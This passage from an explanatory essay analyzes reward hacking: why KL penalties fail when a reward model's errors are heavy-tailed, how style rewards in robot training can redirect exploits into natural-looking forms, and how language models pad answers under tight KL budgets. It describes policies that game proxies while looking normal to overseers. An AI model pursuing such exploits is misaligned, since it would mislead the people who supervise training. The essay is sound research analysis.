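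Suppose $c = 10$, $t = 10{,}000$, and the original policy's chance of getting a reward above $t$ is $t^{-3}$, or one in a trillion. The new policy gets a reward above 10,000 once in 1,000 answers. Rewards above the threshold average $1.5t$ for this power law, so the mean rises by about 15, with a KL divergence of only 0.02 nats. If the original chance is $e^{-t}$ instead, the same change raises the mean by about 10 and gives a KL divergence of about 10 nats.

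| Threshold $t$ | New frequency of rewards above $t$ | KL cost if the tail is $t^{-3}$ | KL cost if the tail is $e^{-t}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10 | 1.06 nats | 9.7 nats |
| 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.02 nats | 10.0 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0003 nats | 10.0 nats |

The KL divergence stays small in the power-law case because it uses the logarithm of the probability ratio. With $t = 10{,}000$, the policy makes extreme rewards a billion times as likely as before, but the logarithm of a billion is only 20.7, and the KL divergence averages this over all answers, of which only 1 in 1,000 gets an extreme reward. (The chi-squared divergence, which has no logarithm, is about a million for the same change.) Under the exponential tail, extreme rewards are so improbable that even the logarithm of the ratio grows in proportion to $t$, so aiming for bigger rewards does not reduce the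 KL divergence needed for a given increase in average reward.

When the tail is light, limiting KL divergence does limit the reward. The penalized objective is at most $\beta \log Z$, so the average proxy reward is at most $\beta\,(D_{\mathrm{KL}} + \log Z)$, and $Z$ is finite for a light tail once $\beta$ is large enough. Kwa and colleagues also show that the average reward approaches the reference policy's average as the KL divergence goes to zero. For normally distributed rewards with standard deviation $\sigma$, a divergence of $d$ nats can raise the mean by at most $\sigma\sqrt{2d}$. The 0.02 nats that raised the mean by 15 under the power law would raise it by at most $0.2\,\sigma$ here.

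### From rewards to language models

A language model's KL penalty compares the probabilities of tokens, not of rewards. Kwa and colleagues prove that the result still holds. Their proof uses the facts that adding a given token to a text always produces the same longer text and that the reward depends only on the finished text.

The construction first reweights complete answers, as before, multiplying the probability of every answer that scores above $t$ by one factor and the probability of every other answer by another. Answers within each group keep their relative probabilities, so the KL divergence between the new and original distributions is the same for answers as for rewards. The policy then gives each possible next token its probability under the new distribution, given the text so far. This policy produces exactly the new distribution of answers, and its per-token penalties add up,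 on average, to the same small KL divergence.

In the example with $t = 10{,}000$, this model writes just like the reference in 999 of 1,000 answers. Someone reading 100 of its answers has a 90 percent chance of seeing nothing unusual. But a reward above 10,000 would stand out in any training log where the other rewards are near zero.

The result for light tails applies to the true reward if the true reward is light-tailed under the reference policy. Its average then approaches its average under the reference policy as the KL divergence approaches zero. The average proxy reward can therefore go to infinity while the average true reward ends up no higher than it started. This holds regardless of how the error depends on the true reward.

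This result is milder than the word "catastrophic" suggests, because reward hacking, as defined here, requires the true reward to fall, and in this limit it only fails to rise. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which over-optimizing a measure is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. It proves that the tail of the gap between measure and goal determines which form occurs. Kwa and colleagues prove the weak form. But the true reward can fall if very bad outcomes are heavy-tailed too. If the reference policy occasionally causes disasters, with no limit to how bad they can be, applying the same construction to them gives policies with a tiny KL divergence and a terrible true reward.

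### When light tails are enough

Kwa and colleagues also prove that the best policy's average true reward grows without bound as $\beta$ goes to zero, provided that the true reward has no upper limit and that the error and the true reward are both light-tailed and independent of each other under the reference policy.

The exponential tilt gives a quick way to see this. Write $\varepsilon$ for the error, so that $\tilde{R} = R + \varepsilon$. Since $e^{\tilde{R}/\beta} = e^{R/\beta}\,e^{\varepsilon/\beta}$, the tilt reweights the two parts separately, and the true reward ends up with the same distribution as if training had maximized the true reward itself. The error uses up some KL divergence but does no other harm. For example, if $R$ and $\varepsilon$ are normal with standard deviations 2 and 1, the best policy raises the average true reward by $4/\beta$ and the average error by $1/\beta$,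 so four-fifths of the improvement is real at any $\beta$. (Taking $\beta$ all the way to zero requires $Z$ to be finite at every $\beta$, so the tails must be lighter than any exponential.)

Independence is a strong assumption, and the researchers say that real reward models seem to violate it. A weaker condition, that the reward model's errors average zero at every level of true reward, is not enough. They give a counterexample in which the true reward is normal with standard deviation 1. When the true reward lies between −1 and 1, the error is normal with mean zero and standard deviation 2. Otherwise there is no error.

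If we keep only the answers that score at least 10, almost all of them are ordinary answers with large errors, and their average true reward is only about 0.6. An answer that deserves a 10 turns up about once in $10^{23}$ tries, while an ordinary answer with a large enough error turns up about 4 times in 10 million. Kwa and colleagues say that the average true reward goes to 0 as the threshold rises. It goes to 1, because the selection favors the best of the ordinary answers. Their point still holds, since the average would have grown without limit if the errors were independent.

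To check that their result isn't specific to KL divergence, Kwa and colleagues also study a different model of optimization, which keeps everything that scores above a threshold. They assume that the error and the true reward are independent. If the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than the true reward's, raising the threshold eventually returns the average true reward to its value without any selection, because a huge score probably consists of a huge error and an ordinary true reward. If the error's tail is lighter than any exponential, the average true reward grows without limit, under a mild extra condition.

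*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) analyzes this kind of selection without assuming that the error is independent of the goal. It finds that a heavy-tailed error can produce the strong, harmful form of Goodhart's law even when the goal is light-tailed. The goal also deteriorates faster when the error's tail is somewhat lighter, so a lighter tail isn't automatically safer.

### Are the errors of real reward models heavy-tailed?

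Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other called Starling 7B-alpha. They could measure only the proxy reward, but the proxy's tail is reasonable evidence about the error's tail. A heavy-tailed error would make the proxy heavy-tailed too, unless a heavy-tailed true reward happened to cancel it, which they consider unlikely.

They scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens with each model. They also had Llama 2 7B-chat write 16,000 texts of up to 133 tokens, which they scored with Starling. The Pythia model's scores on random tokens looked approximately normal, and so did Starling's scores on Llama's texts. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, with one outlier and a heavier tail than a normal distribution's. The researchers gave more weight to the results on Llama's texts because a language model is a more realistic reference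 than a random token generator.

Sampling alone can't settle the question, because 16,000 texts will almost never include a one-in-a-trillion event. So the researchers also searched for high-scoring inputs with an algorithm that repeatedly swaps tokens to raise the score. The best input it found scored 2.24, compared with an average of −0.33 for Llama's own texts, and Llama would produce it with a probability of about $e^{-1340}$. A policy that used this input 1 percent of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13.35 nats and gain about 0.026 in average reward. That is a very small gain for so much divergence, since a policy with the same 13.35 nats could restrict itself to the best-scoring 1 in 630,000 of Llama's ordinary texts.

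These results suggest that both models are light-tailed. But the search covered a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, and both models are small and old by current standards.

Later work hasn't overturned the finding, but it hasn't tested it thoroughly. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, note that widely used open reward models still often look roughly light-tailed on the kind of prompts they were built for. Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, estimated tails separately for 500 prompts, using 1,024 answers to each, and found large differences between prompts. But they rescale rewards to between 0 and 1 and call a tail heavy when many answers score near the maximum. A reward with a maximum can't be heavy-tailed in the theorem's sense, so their estimates don't show whether the theorem applies.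 They do suggest that pooling all prompts, as Kwa and colleagues did, could hide a few on which the reward model behaves very differently.

Tail estimates are also easy to get wrong. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, measured the toxicity of texts from four language models and estimated the *tail index*, a number that is positive for power laws, zero for exponential tails and negative for distributions with a hard upper limit. Three apparent findings turned out to be false:

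- With 2,000 prompts, adding noise to one model's inputs seemed to raise its tail index by 0.28. With 30,000 prompts the difference was 0.009.
- Indices of about 0.9 to 1.2 suggested very heavy tails, but they arose because the toxicity scores couldn't exceed 1. After a transformation that removed the limit, the indices were close to zero.
- Two models appeared to differ when the tail was defined as the top 3 percent of scores, but not at any of the other four cutoffs.

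Zhou considers the corrected results consistent with those of Kwa and colleagues, whose reward models had no such upper limit. However, toxicity scores are not reward-model errors. Some heavy-tailed distributions also have an index near zero, including the lognormal, whose index is exactly zero.

Even if today's reward models have light tails, future rewards may not. Language models increasingly learn from outcomes in software or the outside world instead of a reward model's score, and some outcomes, such as financial returns, are heavy-tailed. Programs trained in physics simulators have sometimes exploited bugs to reach values thousands of times larger than normal. A language model that persuaded its grader to record an extremely large number would have found a similar exploit.

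### Which has the heavier tail, the error or the true reward?

If outcomes in the world are heavy-tailed, the true reward may be heavy-tailed too. Somebody who invests money for a client, for example, wants the rare enormous gain. When a reader asked about this case in a public discussion of the theorem, one of the researchers replied that almost anything could happen, because a KL penalty barely restricts the average of any heavy-tailed quantity. The true reward and the error could both become infinite, or only one of them could.

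A prediction therefore needs further assumptions. Suppose the true value and the error are independent, and optimization means selecting everything above a threshold. As the threshold rises, whichever has the heavier tail goes to infinity and the other gains nothing, unless the tails are very similar. The researcher expected the error to have the heavier tail by default, because Goodhart's law is common in practice and reward hacking often produces extremely high scores. The reader expected both tails to be very heavy and about equally so, and concluded that without independence, one could use the theory to justify nearly any outcome.

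Neither of them had measurements. The researcher conceded that the errors might be smaller than the true reward if the reward model were as capable as the policy and kept learning from new data. He also said that, without independence, the most important factor is how good the outcomes with extreme errors actually are. This seems right, and we can't determine that from the tail of the error alone. A trading program's largest scores are worthless if they come from an accounting bug, but the client may still be delighted if they come from an excellent investment whose value the proxy overstates.

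### Would training find such a policy?

The theorem shows that policies with a huge proxy reward and a tiny KL divergence exist. It doesn't show that training will find one.

Under a heavy tail, $Z$ is infinite, so the exponential tilt can't be used to predict where training will end up. For any fixed $\beta$, no policy is best, because every policy can be improved by making some rare, huge reward slightly more likely. The outcome therefore depends on how the training algorithm searches. Kwa and colleagues themselves think that in many runs the KL divergence would grow along with the proxy reward, in which case the true reward might rise too.

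They are more worried about training that caps the KL divergence or adjusts $\beta$ to hold it near a target. Suppose the cap is 0.5 nats and the true reward is normal with standard deviation 1. A policy that uses all of the allowed divergence to write better answers raises its average true reward by at most 1. If the error exceeds a large $x$ with probability $x^{-3}$, a policy that instead uses it all on exploits with errors above a million can produce them about 1.4 percent of the time, which raises its average proxy reward by about 20,000. A policy that maximizes the proxy under this cap therefore has almost no incentive to write better answers.

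The researchers tested this on a real language model, Pythia 1B, with a KL target of 0.5. They treated a reward model's score as the true reward and trained on a proxy, which was that score plus an artificial heavy-tailed error that depended on how many times "the" appeared. Midway through training, the model wrote reasonable text that used "the" somewhat too often. Later, its answers repeated "the" a very large number of times, and the proxy reward exceeded a billion.

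The experiment shows that a KL target may fail to prevent hacking when the error is heavy-tailed. But the researchers planted the exploit themselves, and they warn that the outcome depends on the training settings. The trained model also regularly fills its answers with "the", so it has moved far from its reference and isn't much like the policy in the theorem, which behaves normally almost all the time.

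This exploit was also unusually easy to find. Reinforcement learning can only reinforce behavior that the policy tries, and a run that samples ten million answers will almost certainly never produce an exploit with a probability of one in a trillion. But here one extra "the" earns a little more reward and a second earns more, so training can reach the extreme answers in small steps. A heavy tail is probably most dangerous when moderate versions of the exploit are common enough to discover and lead to more extreme ones.

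Best-of-$n$ sampling avoids some of these complications because it involves no training. Kwa and colleagues simulated it with up to 65,536 candidates, drawing a true reward and an independent error for each and keeping the candidate with the highest sum. When the error had a standard deviation, they made the true reward's twice as large. With a normal error, the selected candidate's true reward kept rising as the number of candidates grew. With moderately heavy-tailed errors, it rose at first and, in five of six cases, began to fall at around 100 to 1,000 candidates. With an extremely heavy-tailed error, selection hardly improved the true reward. So moderate optimization can be useful even where the theory predicts failure in the limit.

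Zhang and colleagues made the tail of the reward scores heavier without changing which answers the reward model preferred. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on scores from a small reward model and used a stronger reward model as the true reward. In some runs they raised the size of each score to the power of 6, 8 or 10 and kept its sign. With a power of 8, a score of 0.5 becomes 0.004 and a score of 3 becomes 6,561, so a few answers can dominate training. Under a KL penalty, the true reward then rose and later collapsed as the policy moved away from the reference. The collapse appeared only with the transformed scores, which is good evidence that the tail matters separately from the ranking, although developers would not deliberately transform rewards this way.

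In another experiment, they trained a policy to attack a reward model with strange token sequences. With a KL penalty, the upper tail of the rewards became heavier than a normal distribution's, while the score from a separate reward model rose and then fell. This suggests that measuring the tail on ordinary text may not reveal the rewards a policy gets once it starts exploiting the reward model. But the experiment doesn't test the theorem directly, because the theorem concerns the tail under the reference policy, not under a policy that has already learned the exploit. Also, a tail can be heavier than a normal distribution's and still count as light.

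### Bounding the reward

One remedy is to cap the reward. If no answer can earn more than $M$ points above the average, a policy that produces an extreme answer once in 1,000 times gains at most $M/1{,}000$ from it. The construction in the theorem then fails, because it relies on rewards that grow as fast as their probability shrinks. Every reward model with a limited input length already has a highest possible score, because it has finitely many possible inputs. Kwa and colleagues still treat its scores as effectively heavy-tailed if they reach large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution describes them well over their range.

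Developers can enforce a lower limit by *clipping*, which replaces any reward outside a chosen range with the nearest value inside it. Researchers who train programs to play Atari games commonly clip changes in score to between −1 and 1. Clipping would have prevented the failure with the word "the".

However, clipping can misstate the goal when extreme outcomes matter. Suppose a trading program gains 1 dollar on 99 days out of 100 and loses 1,000 dollars on the other. It loses about 9 dollars a day on average. If its designers clip each day's reward to between −1 and 1, the average reward is 0.98, and training will encourage the strategy. The clipped reward is light-tailed, but it understates the losses that could bankrupt the client.

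It also matters where the designers apply the limit. Kwa and colleagues consider an objective that bounds the *average* reward instead of each individual reward, and then subtracts a KL penalty. When the error is heavy-tailed, a policy can bring the average close to its bound with almost no KL divergence, after which it can improve the objective only by reducing the penalty. Every nearly optimal policy therefore stays very close to the reference and gains almost no true reward.

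### Hacking without heavy tails

Bounding each reward rules out the heavy-tailed failure but not reward hacking. The fabricated medical answers scored only 2 points, yet they became common under a weak penalty. Models can also game tests when the reward is pass or fail.

Gao and colleagues observed overoptimization in language models, yet the open reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined looked light-tailed, and light-tailed errors should not cause overoptimization if they are independent of the true reward. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors aren't independent. Optimizing a policy for errors that raise its score may produce text with features that people dislike, so the true reward falls as the error rises. Kwa and colleagues also think it's possible that the reward models used by Gao and colleagues had heavy-tailed errors while the open ones did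 not, or that a better search would find heavy tails in the open ones too.

Heavy-tailed error is therefore enough to break the guarantee that a KL penalty offers, but hacking can also happen when the error is light-tailed. Showing that a reward model has light tails rules out one way for the penalty to fail. To expect good results from a weak penalty, a developer would also need to know how the errors relate to what people want. The counterexample with unbiased errors shows that it is not enough for the reward model to be right on average at every level of quality.

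## The case that a style reward hides the exploit

A KL penalty fails when the proxy's error is heavy-tailed, because a policy can behave like its reference almost all the time and exploit the proxy only rarely. A style reward might fail differently, since a character could move like the recordings at every moment and still pursue the wrong goal.

Suppose a company wants a humanoid robot to patrol a building at night, and its engineers reward only walking speed. In training, the robot may learn to exploit a flaw in the simulator by vibrating its feet to move faster, which anyone watching would notice. The engineers then add a style reward learned from recordings of people walking, and the vibration disappears. But the robot still gets more reward for walking laps of the lobby than for checking rooms, because stopping at each door lowers its average speed. This exploit is harder to notice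 because the robot looks normal as it walks laps.

A style reward can have three different effects on an exploit. It *prevents* the exploit if the policy stops earning proxy reward at the expense of the true reward. It changes the exploit's *form* if the policy still does this, but with different movements. It reduces the exploit's *visibility* if the people supervising training become less likely to notice it. In this example the style reward prevents the vibration, but the rooms stay unchecked, so the hacking continues in another form. Its visibility depends on what the engineers look at, since they will probably miss it in ten seconds of video but will notice it if they count the checked rooms.

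### How adversarial motion priors work

The method in *AMP* is called an *adversarial motion prior*. Recordings of people and animals show poses but not the forces that produced them, so training can't compare the character's actions with the recorded ones. Peng and colleagues compare pairs of successive states instead. Their policy acts 30 times a second, so each pair covers a thirtieth of a second of movement. Training repeats these steps:

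1. Run the policy in the simulator and store the character's states and task rewards.
2. Give each pair of successive states to the discriminator, which outputs a score $D$, and convert the score into a style reward.
3. Add the task reward and the style reward, each multiplied by its weight.
4. Update the discriminator on a batch of recorded pairs and an equally large batch of pairs from the character's current and past runs.
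5. Update the policy to increase the combined reward.

The discriminator minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{recorded}}\big[(D-1)^2\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{policy}}\big[(D+1)^2\big] + \frac{w}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{recorded}}\big[\|\nabla D\|^2\big].$$

The two squared errors push the score toward 1 on recorded pairs and toward −1 on the policy's pairs. Earlier methods of this kind used a logarithmic loss, which flattens out when the discriminator is confident, leaving the policy little information about how to improve. The last term, a *gradient penalty* with $w = 10$, discourages steep changes in the score around recorded movements, because they can make the policy overshoot realistic motion and training oscillate. When Peng and colleagues removed parts of their method one at a time, removing this penalty hurt performance most.

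The style reward is

$$r_S = \max\big(0,\; 1 - 0.25\,(D-1)^2\big).$$

The style reward $r_S$ equals 1 when $D = 1$, 0.75 when $D = 0$, and 0 when $D = -1$. The character's total reward at each step is $w_G\,r_G + w_S\,r_S$, where $r_G$ is the task reward.

### Which divergence the discriminator approximates

Peng and colleagues, citing earlier work on image generation, state that the least-squares loss minimizes the Pearson chi-squared divergence between the recorded transitions and the policy's. This divergence behaves very differently from the chi-squared divergence that Laidlaw and colleagues recommend, despite the similar name.

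Let $p$ be the frequency of some transition under the policy and $q$ its frequency in the recordings. Without the gradient penalty, the best score for that transition minimizes $q(D-1)^2 + p(D+1)^2$, which gives

$$D = \frac{q-p}{q+p}.$$

If we substitute this into the loss and sum over all transitions, the result is

$$2 - \sum \frac{(p-q)^2}{p+q} \;=\; 2 - 2\,\chi^2\!\left(p \,\Big\|\, \tfrac{p+q}{2}\right).$$

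The discriminator therefore measures the chi-squared divergence between the policy's transitions and an even mixture of the policy's and the recorded transitions. Half of the mixture comes from the policy, so this divergence cannot exceed 1. The chi-squared divergence from the recordings alone would be infinite if the policy made even one movement that isn't in them.

Substituting the same score into the style reward gives

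$$r_S = 1 - \left(\frac{p}{p+q}\right)^2.$$

With an ideal discriminator, a movement gets a style reward of 0.75 if the policy makes it exactly as often as the recorded people do, and no policy can sustain a higher average. The reward is 0.56 if the policy makes the movement twice as often as they do, 0.17 if it makes it ten times as often, and zero if the movement never occurs in the recordings. Real discriminators only approximate these values, partly because the gradient penalty smooths their scores.

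### Two ways past the style reward

When the task and style rewards are weighted equally, an exploit earns more total reward than honest behavior if it gains more task reward than it loses in style reward. The style loss can't exceed 1 per step, whereas a KL penalty has no upper limit. For a policy that has been matching the recordings, the style loss is about 0.75 per step.

The table gives illustrative average rewards per step for the patrol robot. In the last column, the task reward has a weight of 0.1.

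| Behavior | Task reward (speed) | Style reward | Total, task reward only | Total, equal weights | Total, style weight 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking rooms | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.675 | 0.735 |
| Vibrating feet | 1.00 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.525 | 0.145 |
| Walking laps | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.775 | 0.755 |

Without a style reward, vibration scores highest. At equal weights it scores lowest, because it gains only 0.2 to 0.4 points of task reward and loses 0.7 points of style. But if the flaw in the simulator let the robot reach a speed worth 2 points, vibration would total 1.025 at equal weights and score highest again. The engineers could fix this by capping the task reward or raising the style weight.

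Neither remedy works on the laps. They earn more reward than checking rooms by 0.2 times the task weight, or 0.1 at equal weights and 0.02 in the last column. This difference shrinks as the style weight grows but stays positive. With an extremely high style weight, it might become too small for training to detect, and the robot would just reproduce the recorded movements and still have no reason to check the rooms.

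The table is based on the assumption that walking laps and checking rooms lose equally little style reward. But an ideal discriminator's output also depends on how often a movement occurs. If a robot circling the lobby turned left four times as often as the recorded walkers, its left turns would receive a style reward of only 0.36. Checking rooms can lose style reward too. If the recordings contain only walking, opening a door receives none, and the style reward then favors the laps.

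*AMP* shows that narrow recordings can interfere with a task. Peng and colleagues trained characters to move at target speeds between 1 and 5 meters per second. With recordings of walking, jogging and running, the characters achieved 0.90 of the maximum task reward. With only walking recordings, they never broke into a run and achieved 0.46. With only running recordings, they couldn't slow down enough and achieved 0.63. So a style reward can suppress movements that the task requires, just as it can suppress an exploit.

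The discriminator receives no information about the task, and an hour of patrolling is made up of nearly the same 1/30-second movements as an hour of walking laps.

A designer can give the discriminator more information. In *PhysHSI*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained humanoid robots to carry boxes, sit down, lie down and stand up. Their discriminator receives short sequences of states that include the object's position. The researchers consider this crucial for long tasks because it lets the discriminator distinguish approaching a box from lifting, carrying or placing it. A robot that made carrying motions with no box in its hands would therefore lose style reward. Preparing the recordings takes more work, however. They showed only people, so the researchers marked the moments of contact by hand and inferred where the box must have been.

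### Evidence that style rewards remove exploits

The best evidence for style rewards comes from Escontrela, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Motion Priors Make Good Substitutes for Complex Reward Functions*. They trained a four-legged robot, the A1, to follow speed and turning commands. The style reward came from 4.5 seconds of motion capture of a German Shepherd and had a weight of 0.65, while the task reward had a weight of 0.35.

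They compared this with two alternatives. One replaced the learned style reward with 13 hand-built terms, most of which penalize specific kinds of bad movement, such as collisions or abrupt changes of action. The other used the task reward alone. To measure efficiency they used the *cost of transport*, which is mechanical power divided by weight times speed. These are their results in simulation at the lowest and highest of four commanded speeds:

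| Reward used in training | Speed reached when commanded 0.4 m/s | Speed reached when commanded 1.6 m/s | Cost of transport at 0.4 m/s | Cost of transport at 1.6 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task and learned style | 0.36 | 1.52 | 1.07 | 1.12 |
| Task and 13 hand-built terms | 0.41 | 1.67 | 1.54 | 1.41 |
| Task only | 0.42 | 1.61 | 14.03 | 5.18 |

With the task reward alone, the robot followed the commanded speeds closely by vibrating its legs against the ground, which exploited inaccuracies in the simulator. The researchers judged this too violent to try on the real robot, so they studied it only in simulation. The policy trained with the learned style reward ran on the real robot. It was slightly less accurate than the vibrating policy but used 5 to 13 times less energy for the same weight and distance. Here the style reward prevented the exploit and produced usable walking.

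The limit on the style reward did not matter here because the exploit added little task reward. The main part of the task reward is an exponential of the speed error. If each policy's error had stayed at its average for the highest speed, this part would have been about 0.99 for the vibrating policy and 0.92 for the policy with the learned style. A gain of 0.07 is far too small to make up for losing most of the style reward.

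The source of the reward error also matters. A simulator is least accurate for violent contacts and extreme motor speeds, and dogs avoid both. Keeping the robot close to a dog's movements therefore kept it where the simulator was reliable. The same reasoning supports the KL penalty. The patrol robot's reward, however, is wrong because speed is a poor measure of patrolling, even when the robot moves naturally and the physics is perfect.

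The comparison with the hand-built terms is less conclusive. The learned style had a lower cost of transport at all four speeds, 0.93 to 1.12 compared with 1.37 to 1.54 for the hand-built terms. Escontrela and colleagues attribute this to the efficient movement that dogs have evolved and to the robot changing gait with speed. But the hand-built reward had only a small penalty on torque and no term for energy, so a different set of terms might have narrowed the gap. Still, the result shows that a few seconds of recordings can replace a lot of manual tuning.

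The real robot also followed commands for speeds that do not appear in the German Shepherd clips, and it steered through a course with sharp turns. The researchers present this freedom to leave the recordings as an advantage over methods that track a recorded motion frame by frame. It is an advantage, but it also allows exploits, because the combined reward lets the policy depart from the recordings for any large enough gain in task reward, whether or not the designers would approve.

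Other results support the same conclusion. In simulation, Wang and colleagues' robots carried boxes successfully in 91 percent of trials, compared with 73 percent for their reinforcement-learning baseline, and lay down successfully in 98 percent, compared with 77 percent.

*ASE* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2022) reports more mixed results with a simulated gladiator. One network first learned to perform a wide range of skills from 187 recorded clips, and a second network then learned to choose among these skills for each new task. Policies trained from scratch on the task reward alone scored higher on four of five tasks. For instance, they achieved 0.67 of the maximum reward for moving to a target location, while the skill-based policies achieved 0.45. The policies trained from scratch often earned their reward with wild, energetic movements that threw the character toward its target.

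An animator would call those movements an exploit, because animators also want movement to look natural. To someone who only cared about reaching the target, they would be an excellent solution that the behavior prior had removed. So whether the prior prevented hacking or reduced performance depends on the true reward.

### Exploits in systems that use a style reward

Wang and colleagues saw exploitation while the style reward was active. Their box-carrying robot earned rewards for several stages in sequence, and it tended to take shortcuts with fast, jerky movements, especially late in training. In response, they started with a small style weight to leave room for exploration and gradually raised it. They also added a separate penalty to encourage smooth motion.

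The limit on the style reward predicts this exploit. Their style reward has a different formula, $-\log(1-D)$, where the discriminator's score $D$ is between 0 and 1. Against an ideal discriminator, the reward is about 0.69 when the policy matches the recordings and falls to zero for movements absent from them, so jerky motion can again lose only a limited amount of style reward. Rewards that add up over several stages can outweigh that loss. Because the shortcuts looked unnatural, raising the style weight was a sensible remedy.

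Boxing offers more opportunity for exploits that look normal. In *RoboStriker*, Yin, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained humanoid robots to box using about 14 minutes of recordings of professional boxers. The robots practiced on a stationary opponent and then fought each other. The reward for a fight weighted the task at 0.8 and style at 0.2.

One part of the task reward pays the robot for having its fists close to the opponent's torso. Without further conditions, a robot could collect this reward by standing in front of the opponent with its arms out. To prevent such "passive exploitation", the researchers multiply the reward by a gate that depends on how fast the fist moves toward the target:

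$$g = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-10\,(s - 0.8)}},$$

where $s$ is the fist's speed toward the torso. A motionless fist has a gate value of 0.0003, so it earns almost nothing. At a speed of 1.2 the value is 0.98. As the formula stands, though, $s$ includes the speed of the whole body. A robot that marches toward its opponent at a speed of 1 with its fists still would have a gate value of 0.88.

The reward for landing a hit is stricter. Yin and colleagues write that simple rewards for contact often lead to pushing, leaning or passive collisions. They therefore subtract the robot's torso speed from its fist speed, so that walking into the opponent doesn't count as a punch. For a hit to count, the fist speed must also exceed a threshold, and there must be enough force on both the robot's wrist and the opponent's torso.

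Yin and colleagues say that simple contact rewards often lead robots to lean and push, but they do not say that they saw this while the style reward was active. None of their experiments restores the simpler rewards to test whether robots still lean and push under the style reward. Their design shows only that they did not rely on the style reward to rule out these behaviors.

Their weights suggest that they were right not to. A hit has an additional weight of 50, so a step with a valid hit adds 0.8 × 50, or 40 points, to the total. A perfect style reward adds 0.2 points per step. At 50 steps a second, one hit is worth four seconds of perfect style. If leaning on the opponent had counted as a hit, the style reward could hardly have prevented it. Leaning might not have lowered the style reward much anyway, since leaning forward with a raised guard looks like normal boxing.

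The style reward helped in other ways. Without it, the share of offensive attempts that landed fell from 0.685 to 0.490, and Yin and colleagues describe the strikes as erratic. But the hit rate counts contacts above 10 newtons, so it may not distinguish a clean punch from a hard shove.

A policy can also exploit the style reward itself. Ordinarily the discriminator keeps learning, so it gives a lower score to movements the policy overuses. Freezing the discriminator removes this correction. A movement then earns the same style reward however often the policy repeats it, and some odd movements may score highly only because the discriminator never encountered them in training. *ASE* reports that earlier work often observed unnatural behavior that exploited quirks of a frozen discriminator. *ASE* also froze its discriminator, so that new tasks would need no recordings, but found that this kind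 of exploitation largely disappeared. The paper attributes this to its network of learned skills, which limited the movements the character could make.

A style reward can fail even when the discriminator keeps learning and no task reward competes with it. In *AMP*, Peng and colleagues trained a character to imitate a recorded front flip, and it learned to shuffle forward without falling over instead. When they removed velocities from the discriminator's inputs, a character that was supposed to roll tended to hold a fixed pose on the ground. In principle the discriminator could have inferred the velocities from successive poses, but in practice the poses weren't enough. Both failures are easy to see, so they suggest that a style reward can be unreliable but not that it hides exploits.

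### Does the style reward hide anything?

These results support the claim that style rewards can prevent exploits that depend on unnatural movement. The formulas also imply that style rewards redirect a policy toward natural-looking exploits if the task reward favors such an exploit and training finds it. Showing that engineers then overlook the exploit would require a different kind of experiment.

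In such an experiment, researchers could deliberately reward the patrol robot for speed, train it with several style weights, and count the rooms it checked at each weight. They would then show short clips to people who didn't know about the flaw and ask whether the robot was doing its job. If the number of checked rooms stayed low while approval rose with the style weight, the style reward would have made the exploit harder to notice without preventing it. Neither Escontrela and colleagues nor Yin and colleagues ran such a test.

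A good objection to the word "hides" is that walking laps looks normal because it is normal walking, and it would look just as normal if training had found it without a style reward. The style reward only made vibrating score lower. On this view it disguised nothing and left the engineers better off, since a robot that walks in circles is better than one that breaks itself by vibrating.

But the vibration was also evidence that the reward was flawed, and while fixing it the engineers might have noticed that speed was the wrong measure. The style reward removed the vibration without changing the task reward. In other cases, a style reward can disguise the exploit itself. If leaning on an opponent earns reward, the style reward encourages the robot to lean in whatever way most resembles boxing. Training then selects directly for exploits that are hard to distinguish from the recorded behavior,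 at least by the features that the discriminator receives.

### Fluent exploits in language models

Overlong answers are a close counterpart in language models. People often prefer a longer answer because it contains more information, so a model trained on their preferences can learn to pad. The padding is fluent, and each sentence may be reasonable.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov et al., 2024) studied methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, such as direct preference optimization. It found that reliance on length was stronger at small KL budgets. If staying closer to the reference suppressed every exploit equally, that reliance should have been weaker.

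A calculation shows why this might happen. Suppose the lengths of a reference model's answers are roughly normally distributed, with a mean of 200 tokens and a standard deviation of 50, and the proxy overrates an answer by 0.01 points for each extra token. Suppose also that the proxy gives 5 undeserved points for a nonsensical phrase that the reference model writes in one answer in a million. The table shows how much proxy reward a policy can gain if it uses its whole KL budget on one exploit or the other.

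| KL budget (nats) | Gain from longer answers | Gain from the nonsensical phrase |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 1.58 | 2.05 |

With a budget of 5 nats, the policy gains most by writing the phrase in about 41 percent of its answers, which any reader would notice. With 0.5 nats, it gains twice as much from length as from the phrase, and the average answer grows from 200 to 250 tokens. With 0.05 nats, it gains about five times as much from length. A tight budget favors exploits close to what the reference already does, since the policy only has to make common behavior somewhat more common.

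The longer answers also read like the reference's own. The way to increase length that departs least from the reference is to multiply the probability of each answer by a factor that depends only on its length. Among answers of 250 tokens, for example, the new policy then has the same distribution as the reference, so a discriminator that compared only answers of equal length could not distinguish the two models.

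The tighter budget still makes answers less padded. As the budget shrinks, the total gain from exploiting length falls from 1.58 to 0.16 points, even though length becomes the best exploit available. Length is also easy to measure, so a developer who plots the average number of tokens during training will see it rise, however natural each answer looks. An exploit such as unwarranted confidence would be harder to detect, because it is just as fluent and there is no simple way to count it.

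## Does the answer depend on how closeness is measured?

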